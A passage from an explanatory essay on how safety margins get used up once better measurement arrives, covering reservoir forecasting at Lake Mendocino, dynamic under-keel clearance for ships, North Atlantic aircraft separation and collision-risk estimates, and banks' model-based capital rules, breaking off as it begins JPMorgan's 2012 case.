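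In December 2012, managers released water from a California reservoir after a large storm. The next year was one of the driest on record in the state, and the lake fell very low. With a forecast, a manager could have seen that no other storm was coming in the next few days and kept some of the water, although no forecast would have predicted that the whole year would be dry.

Delaney, Hartman and colleagues designed and tested a rule for this in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions* (2020). Forecasters produce 61 forecasts of how much water will flow into the lake over the next 15 days. A computer model simulates the reservoir under each forecast and calculates the share that would take it above a critical level. If that share is higher than the managers will tolerate, the model releases water in advance. Managers can tolerate a higher share for later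 dates because there is time to wait for a better forecast.

A simulation applied the new reservoir rule to the weather from 1985 to 2010, using forecasts reconstructed for each day. Median storage at the end of the flood season was 33% higher than under the old rule, and places downstream flooded about as often.

The Corps was more cautious in practice. It first let managers store up to 11,650 extra acre-feet, or 27% of the flood space, between November and the end of February. In the dry winter of 2019–20, this left the lake with about 11,000 acre-feet (19%) more water than the old rule would have.

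The cap keeps the towns from depending entirely on the forecast. If managers have kept to the limit, at least 30,950 acre-feet of the flood space will be empty even when forecasters miss a storm completely. Releasing all the extra water at 2,000 cubic feet per second takes about three days, so managers need a reliable forecast for three or four days rather than 15. They have to finish before the storm arrives, because releases into a river that is already high make the flood worse.

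The test on past weather is less reassuring about extreme floods. Twenty-six years without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failures more frequent than about once in nine years, and towns want protection against much rarer floods. Engineers can run larger, invented storms through the model, but they also have to invent a forecast for each one, and nobody knows how accurate real forecasts of such storms would be.

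### Ships in shallow channels

A loaded ship entering or leaving a port may have only a metre or two of water under it. Many ports set this under-keel clearance with a fixed rule, such as 10% of the ship's draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). The allowance has to cover several movements. A moving ship sinks lower in shallow water because the water speeds up and loses pressure as it passes under the hull, an effect called squat. The ship also leans in turns and wind, and waves make its bow and stern rise and fall.

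A dynamic system calculates these movements for each ship and sailing from measured and forecast tides, waves and currents. The following example uses invented conditions for a bulk carrier 290 metres long and 45 metres wide. Its draught is 18 metres, so its fixed allowance is 1.8 metres. The squat figure comes from a common rule of thumb.

| | Calm day | Day with swell |
|---|---|---|
| Squat at 10 knots | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
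| Leaning (0.5° or 1°) | 0.20 m | 0.39 m |
| Pitching (none or 0.5°) | 0 m | 1.27 m |
| Left from the 1.8 m allowance | 0.75 m | −0.71 m |

On the calm day the ship has 75 centimetres to spare. If the port wants to keep 50, the ship can load 25 centimetres deeper, which is about 3,000 tonnes of extra cargo. On the day with swell, the same fixed allowance could let the ship hit the bottom, though the sum is pessimistic because the worst lean and the worst pitch rarely lower the same part of the hull at the same moment. If swell like this occurs on 2% of days, the fixed allowance is much too small on those days and larger than needed on the rest. In a sheltered port it might never be too small, so a figure from one port is a poor guide to another.

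A fixed under-keel allowance proved dangerous at Whangarei in New Zealand. In 2003 two loaded oil tankers, the *Capella Voyager* in April and the *Eastern Honor* in July, touched bottom in the harbour entrance, where ocean swell makes ships pitch. The port later adopted a dynamic system, which was valuable because it could show when a ship should wait, much as a sensor can show that a power line is already over its limit.

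The calculation also depends on the crew keeping to the assumed speed. At 12 knots instead of 10, squat in the example grows from 0.85 to 1.22 metres, and the increase uses up half of the 75 centimetres. Under a generous fixed rule, a captain running late might still be safe at 12 knots. A ship that has loaded 25 centimetres deeper would have only 13 centimetres left at that speed.

### Who gains, who carries the risk and how long a trial would have to be

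| | Power lines | Lake Mendocino | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Power producers and customers | Water users | Cargo owners and ports |
| Who carries the risk | People in the blackout area or near the line | Towns downstream | Crew, port and coast |
| Time to reverse the decision | 5 to 20 minutes | About 3 days | Until the ship enters the channel |

The people who gain and the people at risk overlap most at Lake Mendocino, where some towns on the river both use the water and could flood. They overlap least for ships, because a mining company earns money from the extra ore, while a stranded ship could close the port to everyone else or spill fuel on the coast. Shipowners still lose if their ship runs aground, so they have more reason for caution than a grid company does if its customers bear most of the losses from a blackout.

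More time to react makes a forecast error less dangerous. Managers at the lake can check several new forecasts before they have to release water. A power line operator has minutes, but can usually cut the flow of power. A ship in a narrow channel may be unable to stop or turn, so the decision to sail has to be right when it is made.

Of the three, only ships provide enough repetitions to learn much about rare failures. OMC International, the Australian company behind the best-known system, has reported more than 100,000 sailings without a grounding since 1993. If the record is complete, it rules out an average grounding rate above about 1 in 33,000 sailings across the ports involved. At that rate, a port with 1,000 such sailings a year could still have one grounding every 33 years.

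The trials on power lines are far too small to show whether dynamic ratings cause more accidents. If a line under the fixed rating sags into a tree once in every 1,000 years of operation, a company with ten lines would expect one such accident in a century. If dynamic ratings tripled the risk, the company would still expect to wait 33 years for the first one. Even in pooled records from 1,000 lines, accidents would rise from about one a year to three, and it would take a few years of data to distinguish that increase from chance.

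Near misses provide evidence more quickly. A port can use satellite positioning to measure how deep a ship sat in the water and compare that with the prediction. A grid company can count the hours in which a line exceeded its measured limit, and dam managers can check how often inflow exceeded the forecast range. These records would reveal errors of ordinary size within a year or two. They are less useful for a failure that no near miss resembles, such as a sensor that has been wrong since installation.

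## Aircraft separation and the collision risk recorded after it was cut

Air traffic over the North Atlantic has a long safety record, which the power line trials lacked. Aircraft crossing between Europe and North America spend hours beyond radar range, so controllers used to keep them very far apart. Since 1997, as instruments improved, authorities have cut the required distances between aircraft vertically, to the side and along the route. Mathematicians estimate the collision risk every year, so it can be tracked after the cuts.

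### How a model and a target set the spacing

Collisions between airliners are too rare for a count of them to measure the risk, so authorities need another method. One idea was to count how often pilots saw an aircraft that had strayed from the next track. But *Assessment of changes in collision risk of North Atlantic air traffic* found that such sightings were too infrequent, relative to collisions, to reveal even a severe change in the risk.

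Authorities calculate the risk instead, using a model that Peter Reich of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment published in 1966. Each aircraft is a box, and two aircraft collide if their boxes overlap in all three directions at once. For aircraft at neighbouring heights on the same route, a simplified version is

risk per flight hour = n × P(side) × P(height)

Here n is the number of times per hour that an aircraft passes another directly above or below its assigned height. P(side) is the chance that the two are in line sideways as they pass, and P(height) is the chance that errors in their heights have eliminated the vertical distance between them. The full model also accounts for aircraft that drift into each other while passing.

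The worldwide standard for 1,000-foot vertical spacing from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, assumes 2.5 passings an hour, a 5.8% chance that the aircraft are in line, and a 1 in 59 million chance that height errors cancel out the spacing. Multiplied together, these give 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. That is half of the 5 per billion allowed by the target level of safety for vertical collisions. The other half is for mistakes such as flying at the wrong height. A separate target, now also 5 per billion, covers collisions between aircraft on neighbouring tracks.

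To approve closer spacing, analysts look for a distance at which the calculated risk stays within the target. The target was the basis of all the reduced distances developed by ICAO and introduced in the North Atlantic in recent years, according to ICAO's *Summary of Discussions and Conclusions of the Sixty First Meeting* (2025). When instruments improve, the calculated risk falls below the target, and authorities can use up this margin by bringing aircraft closer together until the risk rises to the target again. Wilde thought that drivers do something similar without noticing, but in air traffic control it is a written policy. Because the target is a rate per flight hour, it allows more accidents as traffic grows.

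### From 2,000 feet to 1,000

An ordinary altimeter calculates an aircraft's height from air pressure, which changes more slowly with height where the air is thin. A pressure error of one hectopascal makes the altimeter wrong by about 27 feet at sea level but about 96 feet at 37,000 feet. Authorities therefore used to keep aircraft above 29,000 feet at least 2,000 feet apart vertically.

By the 1990s, altimeters and autopilots had improved, and ground stations could check the true heights of passing aircraft. In 1997 the North Atlantic began to use a vertical separation of 1,000 feet. To qualify, an aircraft's altimeter may be wrong by no more than 245 feet, and its autopilot must hold the displayed height to within 65 feet. Two aircraft at the limit of both tolerances and erring towards each other would use up only 620 of the 1,000 feet.

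The change increased the number of usable heights between 29,000 and 41,000 feet from 7 to 13. The region's operating manual, ICAO's *NAT Doc 007* (2023), gives capacity as one reason for the closer spacing. More aircraft can also fly near the height where they burn the least fuel.

Better altimeters can't help a pilot who precisely holds the wrong height. This error is the same kind as the unnoticed fault in the invented power line example, which remained after better monitoring reduced the ordinary errors. Such faults make up most of the remaining risk.

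### Closer together along the tracks

Over the ocean, controllers used to rely on position reports, which crews sent by radio and aircraft later sent automatically about every 15 minutes. In March 2018, the region began allowing aircraft on three core tracks to fly closer together if their navigation and data links met set standards, according to ICAO's *2018 Annual Safety Report* (2019). A year later, it began a trial of satellites that pick up the position signals aircraft broadcast every few seconds. With this data, controllers could cut the distance between aircraft on the same track from about 40 nautical miles to as little as 14.

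Suppose the aircraft behind is 40 knots faster than the one in front. It would close a 40-mile gap in an hour, but a 14-mile gap in only 21 minutes. If a controller got a report every 14 minutes, she might learn about the problem with 7 minutes left, which is very little time to message the crew and have them act. With a report every few seconds, she would have almost 21 minutes.

The region had prepared safety cases for the trial and a business case, which found that closer spacing would pay for itself. But satellite surveillance also has safety benefits that don't require closer spacing. It can show controllers that a pilot has selected a height they didn't approve, before the aircraft reaches it. ICAO estimated that this check could have prevented 22 of the 85 large height errors in 2018.

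The tracks have also moved closer together sideways, from one degree of latitude (60 nautical miles) apart to half a degree. Crews can now mistake a half-degree waypoint for a whole-degree one, because some cockpit displays shorten the coordinates. According to ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report 2024 Edition*, shortened displays and crews' failure to check the waypoints contributed to 29 of the 478 events that experts reviewed that year.

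Closer spacing also makes the region more dependent on satellites. An aircraft usually gets the position it broadcasts from satellite navigation, so interference with those signals can mislead the crew and the controller in the same way. On some aircraft, the affected systems can't recover in flight after passing through an area with interference. The region also relies on satellites for messages between crews and controllers, and ICAO reports that unplanned outages have become more common.

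### The navigation paradox

Old navigation systems were so imprecise that an aircraft at the wrong height would probably miss the others on its route. Satellite navigation has removed much of this accidental protection. Suppose two aircraft with wingspans of 60 metres are on the same route and at the same height, and one passes the other. They collide if their centres are less than 60 metres apart sideways. If their sideways errors follow a bell curve, the chance of this depends on how accurately they navigate:

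| Typical sideways error of each aircraft | Chance that they are in line |
|---|---|
| 2,000 metres | 1.7% |
| 550 metres | 6% |
| 50 metres | 60% |

Aviation experts call this the navigation paradox. In the example, better navigation makes a height mistake about 36 times as dangerous, although it makes each aircraft less likely to stray onto a neighbouring track. Accurate altimeters have a similar effect, because two aircraft wrongly flying at the same flight level will be at almost exactly the same height.

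The remedy is to restore some of the randomness by having crews on the North Atlantic choose at random between flying on the centreline and flying one or two nautical miles to the right of it. This has almost no drawbacks. In November 2024, one crew happened to have chosen the two-mile offset when another aircraft climbed by mistake, without permission, and levelled off beside them at the same height, flying in the same direction.

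Airlines follow the procedure very unevenly. The first three columns of figures in the table show where their aircraft flew in 2025, according to ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report 2025 Edition*. The rows for real airlines leave out a few percent of flights. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, show how often two aircraft with the same habits would choose the same line.

| Airline | Centreline | 1 mile right | 2 miles right | Same line, same direction | Same line, opposite directions |
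|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| Best four, average | 36% | 31% | 27% | 30% | 13% |
| Airline Y | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| Airline Z | 70% | 13% | 11% | 52% | 49% |

Aircraft that offset move to their own right, so two meeting head-on are in line only if both stay on the centreline. Airline Y's policy of always flying one mile to the right therefore works very well against oncoming traffic, but two of its aircraft going the same way are as likely to be in line as if neither had moved. This weakness matters because most traffic on the main tracks flows one way at a time. Y is protected from aircraft ahead and behind only because other airlines vary their offsets.

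ICAO estimated that even with this uneven use, offsets reduced the vertical risk in 2018 by 78%, from 76.4 fatal accidents per billion flight hours to 16.9. According to ICAO's *2016 Annual Safety Report* (2017), the vertical risk in 2016 was 12.6 with offsets and would have been close to the target if every airline had used offsets, which are almost free.

### The risk by year

The table gives the estimates from the region's annual safety reports, in fatal accidents per billion flight hours. The target for vertical risk was 5 throughout. The 2017 and 2019 figures for lateral risk, the risk of collision between aircraft on neighbouring tracks, are calculated from the percentage changes that ICAO reported a year later.

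| Year | Vertical, ignoring offsets | Vertical, with offsets | Lateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 61.6 | 27.2 | 0 |
| 2010 | 71.4 | 23.3 | 0.2 |
| 2011 | 86.2 | 23.9 | 0.7 |
| 2012 | 91.4 | 16.8 | 0 |
| 2013 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 0.2 |
| 2014 | 68.3 | 15.9 | 0 |
| 2015 | 77.4 | 16.4 | 0 |
| 2016 | 56.8 | 12.6 | 8.0 |
| 2017 | 46.1 | – | About 12.8 |
| 2018 | 76.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| 2019 | 52.6 | – | About 13.8 |
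| 2020 | 19.7 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 2021 | – | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | – | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| 2023 | – | 20.3 | 12.7 |
| 2024 | – | 33.1 | 8.1 |
| 2025 | – | 22.0 | 4.9 |

With offsets, the vertical risk was within the target only in 2021, when the pandemic still grounded many aircraft. The risk shows no clear long-run trend. It averaged about 18 from 2009 to 2016 and, weighted by flight hours, about 22 from 2022 to 2025.

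Changes in method make small differences between years hard to interpret. ICAO's *2015 Annual Safety Report* (2016) gives a vertical risk of 16.4, using traffic data from only the two busiest control areas. Adding data from three others reduced it to 11.4. In 2016 the mathematicians calculated a lateral risk of 4.9 with the old method and 8.0 with one that included more of the reported errors. The lateral target has also changed, and the lateral risk in every year in the table would have been acceptable under the 2016 target of 20 per billion hours.

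Aircraft flew 2.39 million hours in this airspace in 2025, more than in any earlier year. The intervals below are calculated from the estimates at that level of traffic. ICAO counts a collision as two fatal accidents because it destroys two aircraft, so the interval between collisions is twice the interval between fatal accidents.

| Estimate | Per billion hours | Years between fatal accidents | Years between collisions |
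|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5 | 84 | 167 |
| Vertical, 2024 | 33.1 | 13 | 25 |
| Vertical, 2025 | 22.0 | 19 | 38 |
| Vertical, 2025, without the two longest events | 12.4 | 34 | 67 |
| Lateral, 2025 | 4.9 | 85 | 171 |

The lateral risk was only 2% below its target, so one more long deviation could have pushed it above the target. Both kinds of collision kill people, so the total matters more than either figure, and the region has adopted a combined estimate, according to ICAO (2025). The two figures for 2025 add up to 26.9, or about one collision every 31 years.

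The annual estimates cover only vertical and lateral risk. They leave out collisions between aircraft following each other on the same track, where satellite surveillance allowed the largest cut in separation. In 2024, experts counted 8 cases in which such aircraft got too close, up from 6 the year before.

### Why the vertical risk rose and fell

The estimated vertical collision risk almost quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, although the required vertical separation stayed at 1,000 feet. Figures from the safety reports can be used to test several explanations for the increase.

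| Year | Height errors per 100,000 flight hours | Minutes at an unprotected height per 100,000 flight hours | Vertical risk per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| 2023 | 4.5 | 13.0 | 20.3 |
| 2024 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 33.1 |
| 2025 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 22.0 |

In 2023 there were slightly fewer errors per hour than in 2022, but they lasted much longer. The time at the wrong height rose about two and a half times, and the risk rose by a similar factor. In 2024 the time fell by 12% but the risk rose by 63%, so each minute at the wrong height must have added much more to the estimate than in 2023. ICAO attributes part of the increase to the annual update of figures for how often aircraft are in line. The northern zone also accounted for about half of the risk. The fall in risk in 2025 is easier to explain, because aircraft spent less time at the wrong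 height.

Most of the risk comes from human mistakes. In 2025 the most common cause of risky events was missed, late or incomplete coordination between control centres. For example, one centre might let an aircraft change height without telling the centre whose airspace it is about to enter. Such errors rose from 1.0 per 100,000 flight hours in 2022 to 2.2 in 2025. The most common mistake by crews was to ignore or misread a data-link message, particularly one that changed their route to a half-degree waypoint. Other crews went around storms without asking for permission in time, or without changing height once they were five miles off their track.

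Most of these mistakes are unrelated to the required separation between aircraft and could have happened under the old rules. The confusion over half-degree waypoints is an exception, because closer tracks brought those waypoints into wider use. This confusion mostly affects lateral risk.

If twice as many aircraft use the same airspace, an aircraft at the wrong height meets others about twice as often, so the collision risk per flight hour should roughly double. When the pandemic cut flight hours by 57% between 2019 and 2020, the vertical risk, ignoring offsets, fell by 63%. ICAO's *2020 Annual Safety Report* attributes the fall in risk to the fall in traffic. But from 2022 to 2024, flight hours rose by only 18% while the risk rose by 276%, so traffic growth explains very little of that increase. In 2025, traffic rose again but the risk fell.

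Crews used to need a separate clearance before they flew over the ocean. The Reykjavik and Santa Maria control areas abolished it in March 2024, and Gander and Bodø followed that December. In Canada, crews misunderstood the new messages so often that controllers went back to giving some route changes by voice. Reported events across the region rose by 38% in 2025, from 478 to 661, and ICAO blames most of the increase on the removal of the clearance.

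Most of those extra events probably added little to the risk. When a crew was following, or about to follow, its flight plan instead of its clearance, controllers stopped the error before the aircraft deviated in 90% of cases. The timing fits poorly too, since the vertical risk had more than doubled in 2023, before the clearances were abolished, and fell in 2025, when far more crews were flying without them. The change may have contributed to the risk in 2024, when ICAO listed it among the causes of height errors. By mid-2026, the region had finished its special monitoring of the change, and Canada and Iceland reported good experiences with it, according to ICAO (2026).

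Better detection and reporting can raise the estimated collision risk even if flying is getting safer, because the estimate counts only known errors. Satellites now reveal errors that controllers would once have missed. The figures since 2023 fit this explanation fairly well, as controllers seem to be finding more errors and correcting them sooner. Height errors per hour were 38% higher in 2025 than in 2023, while the average time at the wrong height per error fell from 2.9 minutes to 1.3.

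However, better detection can't easily explain the rise in 2023, when recorded errors per hour fell. And if earlier estimates missed many errors, the risk was higher than authorities believed while they were approving closer spacing.

A few long events account for much of the estimated vertical risk. Two made up 44% of the 2025 estimate, which would have been 12.4 without them, still two and a half times the target. The official estimate for 2024 was 33.1. ICAO also gives 17.3 without the four longest height errors, one of which lasted 71 minutes, and 39.0 with a long error in the Bodø area, for which the mathematicians had no traffic data.

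Most years have some bad events, so removing the worst ones from a single year makes that year look better than it was. In 2016, removing the two longest events would have cut the vertical risk, ignoring offsets, by 52%. In 2017, when the longest events were shorter, removing the two longest would have cut the risk by only 18%, from 46.1 to 37.9, according to ICAO's *2017 Annual Safety Report* (2018). Averaging over several years handles rare long events better than removing them, and the average for 2022 to 2025 is more than four times the target.

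### No accidents, and a review of the model and the target

No aircraft have collided in this airspace in any of these years. From 2020 to 2025, aircraft flew about 10.7 million hours there. If the estimates of vertical and lateral risk were right, the expected number of collisions in that period was 0.14, and the chance of having none was 87%. If both risks had been exactly on target, that chance would have been 95%, so the absence of collisions was almost equally likely either way. At today's traffic, it would take about 500 years without a vertical collision to show with 95% confidence that the vertical risk meets the target.

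The planning group of states that oversees the region's airspace argues that it is safe anyway. At its 2025 meeting, the group noted that the model dates from the 1960s and suits airspace without surveillance, where controllers can't intervene. It asked for a note in the annual report saying that safety "remained strong", and expected that a better model might immediately reduce the estimates.

This argument is partly right. The estimate is too high because it leaves out two kinds of protection. A controller who sees an aircraft at the wrong height can often move it before it meets another one, and airliners carry an independent system that gives crews traffic warnings and instructions to climb or descend. But the estimate already uses the actual time that aircraft spent at the wrong height, so it falls whenever surveillance helps controllers correct a mistake sooner. A new model should lower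 the estimate further only to account for the chance that a controller would have stepped in before a particular encounter.

That credit may be small for the longest errors. ICAO's *Safety Performance Measures & Targets* (2026), a briefing by the head of the region's safety group, mentions height errors that went undetected for 170 and 77 minutes because of gaps in surveillance. Controllers could not have stepped in if they did not know the aircraft was at the wrong height. Yet the revised model, which the region plans to use from the 2026 figures onwards, will give less weight to unusually long events. This would be reasonable only if controllers had been watching the aircraft the whole time.

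The same briefing says that the region will also review whether the target is realistic for current operations. The figure of 5 per billion is somewhat arbitrary, and the old lateral target was four times as high. But authorities used this target and such models to justify bringing aircraft closer together. If they replace both the target and the models after missing the target for years, it will be hard to tell a real improvement from a more lenient test. They could avoid this by publishing old and new estimates side by side, as they did for lateral risk in 2016, and by recalculating the estimates for earlier years.

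There is also a case for better models even when targets are met. *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control organisations, argues that how well controllers keep aircraft the required distance apart is an increasingly poor guide to risk. Two pairs of aircraft can both be the required distance apart while one pair is flying steadily and the other is about to converge. A model that used the aircraft's actual paths could distinguish between the two pairs.

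Vertical risk varies widely among other airspaces that use the same 1,000-foot spacing, so the spacing alone doesn't determine whether an airspace meets the target. ICAO's *SATMA Activities 2025* puts the risk at about 0.14 per billion hours for the corridor between Europe and South America. ICAO reports that the risk was above 5 per billion hours in 2023 in another airspace, which a North American agency monitors, even though the 63 height errors there lasted only 48 minutes in total.

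### What closer spacing contributed

The instruments performed as authorities expected. In 2024, 90% of the vertical collision risk came from time aircraft spent at the wrong height, so ordinary altimeter error accounted for at most a small part of it. It is much harder to tell whether height mistakes became more dangerous when the spacing was halved.

Halving the vertical spacing made it less dangerous for a crew to fly at a height meant for somebody else, but more dangerous to climb 1,000 feet too far. If the same number of aircraft are spread evenly over 13 heights instead of the old 7, a crew at somebody else's height meets about 46% fewer of them. A crew that climbed 1,000 feet too far used to end up in the empty space between two heights, but now it reaches a height that other aircraft are using. The published estimates don't separate the two kinds of mistake.

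Traffic growth then uses up the benefit of the extra heights. If the number of aircraft rises by 86%, each of the 13 heights is as busy as each of the original 7 was. Flights across the North Atlantic in the busiest week of the year rose by 43% between 2012 and 2024 alone. The extra capacity made some of this growth possible, but airlines would have added flights anyway, perhaps at less efficient heights and times. Nobody kept a comparable part of the ocean at 2,000 feet, so there is no direct way to separate the effect of the spacing from the effects of traffic, navigation and surveillance.

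The promised level of safety has been hard to achieve. The estimated vertical risk has been above the target in almost every year since 2009. The region has responded with offsets, extra checks on crews' routes and better surveillance, but has kept the closer spacing. Going back to 2,000 feet would make flights burn more fuel, and would also create safety risks by pushing the same traffic into fewer heights.

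Researchers are looking at whether to halve the distance again. *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* considers a spacing of 500 feet for aircraft that measure their height by satellite, which is more accurate than using air pressure and doesn't get worse higher up. This would double the capacity of the airspace and save fuel. The study finds that the technical risk could narrowly meet the target, but that problems remain, including with the system that warns crews of nearby traffic. More accurate measurement would not stop a pilot from selecting the wrong height, and with 500-foot spacing an even smaller mistake would put an aircraft at a height another aircraft was using.

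## Studies of banks and markets that relied on risk models

Air traffic authorities calculate a collision risk, compare it with a target and use up the margin between the two. Many banks manage risk similarly, but their margin is money instead of distance. Banks publish figures every quarter, and borrowers default far more often than aircraft collide, so researchers can check whether the margin released by a risk model was spare.

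### Capital and the loss on a bad day

A bank's safety margin is its capital, the part of its funding that comes from its owners instead of lenders. A bank with $100 of assets, such as loans and shares, and $95 of debt has $5 of capital. If its assets lose more than 5% of their value, it can't repay everyone. Its leverage, meaning assets divided by capital, is 20.

Five dollars of capital may be plenty if the assets are short-term government bonds and far too little if they are shares in start-ups. To judge whether its capital is enough, a bank can estimate its value-at-risk. *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) defines this as the smallest loss for which the chance of losing more is below a chosen level. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, but the figure doesn't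 measure how much more.

In an invented example, a trading firm has $40 million of capital and limits its one-day value-at-risk to $10 million. The daily changes in the price of its investments have a standard deviation (volatility) of 1%. On a bell curve, a loss exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the firm can hold about $430 million of investments, 2.33% of which is $10 million. Then markets calm down and the measured volatility halves.

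| | Volatility 1% | Volatility 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest position within the limit | $430m | $860m |
| Value-at-risk | $10m | $10m |
| Leverage | 11 | 22 |
| Loss if the price falls 5% | $21.5m | $43m |
| Capital left after that loss | $18.5m | None |

The firm has doubled its position without breaking its limit or reporting more risk. That may be reasonable if the market has become safer and a 5% fall is now less likely. But a few calm months provide little information about the kind of event that causes a 5% fall. If such an event is as likely as before, the firm has turned a loss it could survive into one that would bankrupt it. This is the same mistake as halving the margin on a power line because a sensor has halved the ordinary errors.

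### Leverage when measured risk falls

Suppose a bank always keeps its capital equal to its value-at-risk. If the estimated loss falls from 5 cents per dollar of assets to 2.5 cents, the bank's leverage rises from 20 to 40.

Adrian and Shin tested this rule on eight large American banks, five of which were investment banks such as Lehman Brothers. They first found that the country's securities firms funded almost all their asset growth between 1990 and 2012 with new debt. The firms' capital hardly changed from quarter to quarter, so their leverage rose whenever they expanded.

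They then compared leverage with measured risk at the five investment banks. Their estimates imply that when value-at-risk per dollar of assets was half as large, leverage was 30% to 39% higher, depending on the statistical method. Under the strict rule, it would have been 100% higher. By this measure, higher leverage offset only part of the apparent safety gain, and the banks' value-at-risk was still 30% to 35% lower relative to their capital. The real response may have been stronger, because published value-at-risk covers mainly a bank's trading while leverage covers everything it owns, and a mismatch like this usually makes a relationship look weaker.

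The rule fits much better for the financial crisis, when measured risk was rising. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, the banks' average leverage fell by more than five times its usual standard deviation, while value-at-risk relative to capital barely changed. The banks reduced leverage by selling assets and withdrawing credit when the financial system was under the most stress.

The banks' estimates were also late. The risk implied by option prices, which reflect how much traders expect share prices to move, peaked in December 2008. The banks' own value-at-risk per dollar of assets peaked about six months later, because they calculated it from past data. Estimates made this way stay low for some time after a crisis has begun.

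Adrian and Shin suggest, as one possible explanation, that lenders may be responsible for the rule. The owners of a bank with a lot of debt are tempted to gamble, since they keep the winnings and the lenders bear much of the loss. Lenders therefore limit how much they will lend for each dollar of capital. In the model, under fairly general conditions, this limit keeps the bank's chance of failure the same in good times and bad. This resembles risk homeostasis, except that the lenders set the target and the bank doesn't need any particular taste for risk.

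If the measured risk is correct, a bank that follows the rule uses up its whole safety gain and is exactly as likely to fail as before. It becomes more likely to fail than before only if the measured risk is too low.

### German banks that used their own estimates

International rules known as Basel II gave banks a direct reason to produce low estimates of risk. Before Germany introduced the rules in 2007, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to a company, however safe the company was. Under the new rules, banks could use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital a bank needed.

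Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the results in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, only 45 large ones adopted the approach, but these made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others. Many companies also borrowed from more than one of these banks. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year, when only one of the banks stood to gain from a low estimate.

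The bank whose capital depended on the estimate put the company's chance of default 22% to 29% lower. Across all loans from 2008 to 2012, the average estimate was 1.8% where it affected capital and 2.6% where it didn't. Yet the loans where it affected capital defaulted slightly more often, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% for the others.

The estimates of default that affected capital were too low in every year, both during Germany's recession and during the recovery. A recession makes most forecasts of default look too optimistic, but the estimates that didn't affect capital were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards.

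The size of the error depended on how much the bank gained from it. Under the regulators' formula, required capital falls fastest when the estimate is already low, so a small reduction there saves the most. The table is for €100 of unsecured lending, with the loans divided by Behn and colleagues into four equal groups according to the bank's estimate.

| Bank's estimate of default | Actual defaults compared with estimate | Capital based on estimate | Capital based on actual defaults |
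|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

With accurate risk estimates, the banks would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Banks with less capital also gave lower risk estimates than better-capitalized banks for the same company in the same year, so the banks with the thinnest margins exaggerated them most.

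### Whether the banks knew

The banks seem to have understood the risk better than their estimates implied. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans where the estimate affected how much capital they had to hold, and 7.9% on the others. The difference also held between loans to the same company. Behn and colleagues could infer the rates, from repayments and company accounts, for only a small share of the loans. The higher interest could have built a reserve against the extra defaults, but the banks that adopted the new approach paid 40% of their profits to shareholders.

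When a loan moved to the new approach, the estimate for that borrower didn't change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have tampered with existing figures. The problem was mostly in new loans. By 2010, banks had underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. This may be because loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions that were hard for a supervisor to check, such as doubts about a company's managers.

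Recorded risk estimates could also be too low without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a company's real chance of default is 2%, and three banks estimate it at 1%, 2% and 3%. The models are right on average, but the bank with the 1% estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan, and its estimate is the one recorded. Behn and colleagues accept that this "winner's curse" may have contributed, though they think the interest rates suggest that the banks knew their estimates were too low.

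The winner's curse can also affect a power grid. If an operator sends extra power down whichever line appears to have the most spare capacity, she will tend to choose lines whose sensors overstate it. Even if the sensors are unbiased on average, they can still overstate capacity when she relies on them most.

Supervisors had approved all of these models, but they checked them one at a time, often with few defaults to go on, and couldn't see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues also found that the gap between the capital requirement and the actual losses was wider in the version of the approach that gave banks more discretion, which suggests that rigid rules hadn't prevented banks from correcting their models.

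### The case for capital that depends on risk

Supporters of risk-based capital argue, with good reason, that the old flat rule gave banks a reason to prefer risky loans. A safe loan and a risky one both needed €8 of capital, but the risky one paid more interest. Requiring less capital for safer loans should steer lending towards safer borrowers.

There is some evidence that it did. The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that kept the old approach, and they increased it most to companies with low estimated default risk. The models supervisors approved were also better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. In the table, the capital that actual defaults would have required rises from €6.10 in the group with the lowest estimates to €14.30 in the group with the highest, so the banks ranked the groups correctly.

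The banks overestimated how safe the safest borrowers were. For that group, required capital fell from €8 under the old rule to €1.90. By the regulators' own formula, actual defaults justified a cut only to €6.10, so less than a third of the reduction was justified. For the riskiest group, the new approach correctly raised the requirement well above €8.

A regulator could use the models' ranking of borrowers without trusting the level of their estimates. Later rules partly do this by setting a minimum for the capital requirement that a bank's models can produce. Behn and colleagues didn't assess whether the extra lending was worth the extra risk, but the reform did benefit companies that got loans they wouldn't otherwise have had.

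### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

A faulty model at JPMorgan, America's largest bank, affected a single portfolio, whereas the small errors in the German study added up over many thousands of loans. A London office that invested the bank's spare cash had built up a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit and helped push the whole bank over its own limit.

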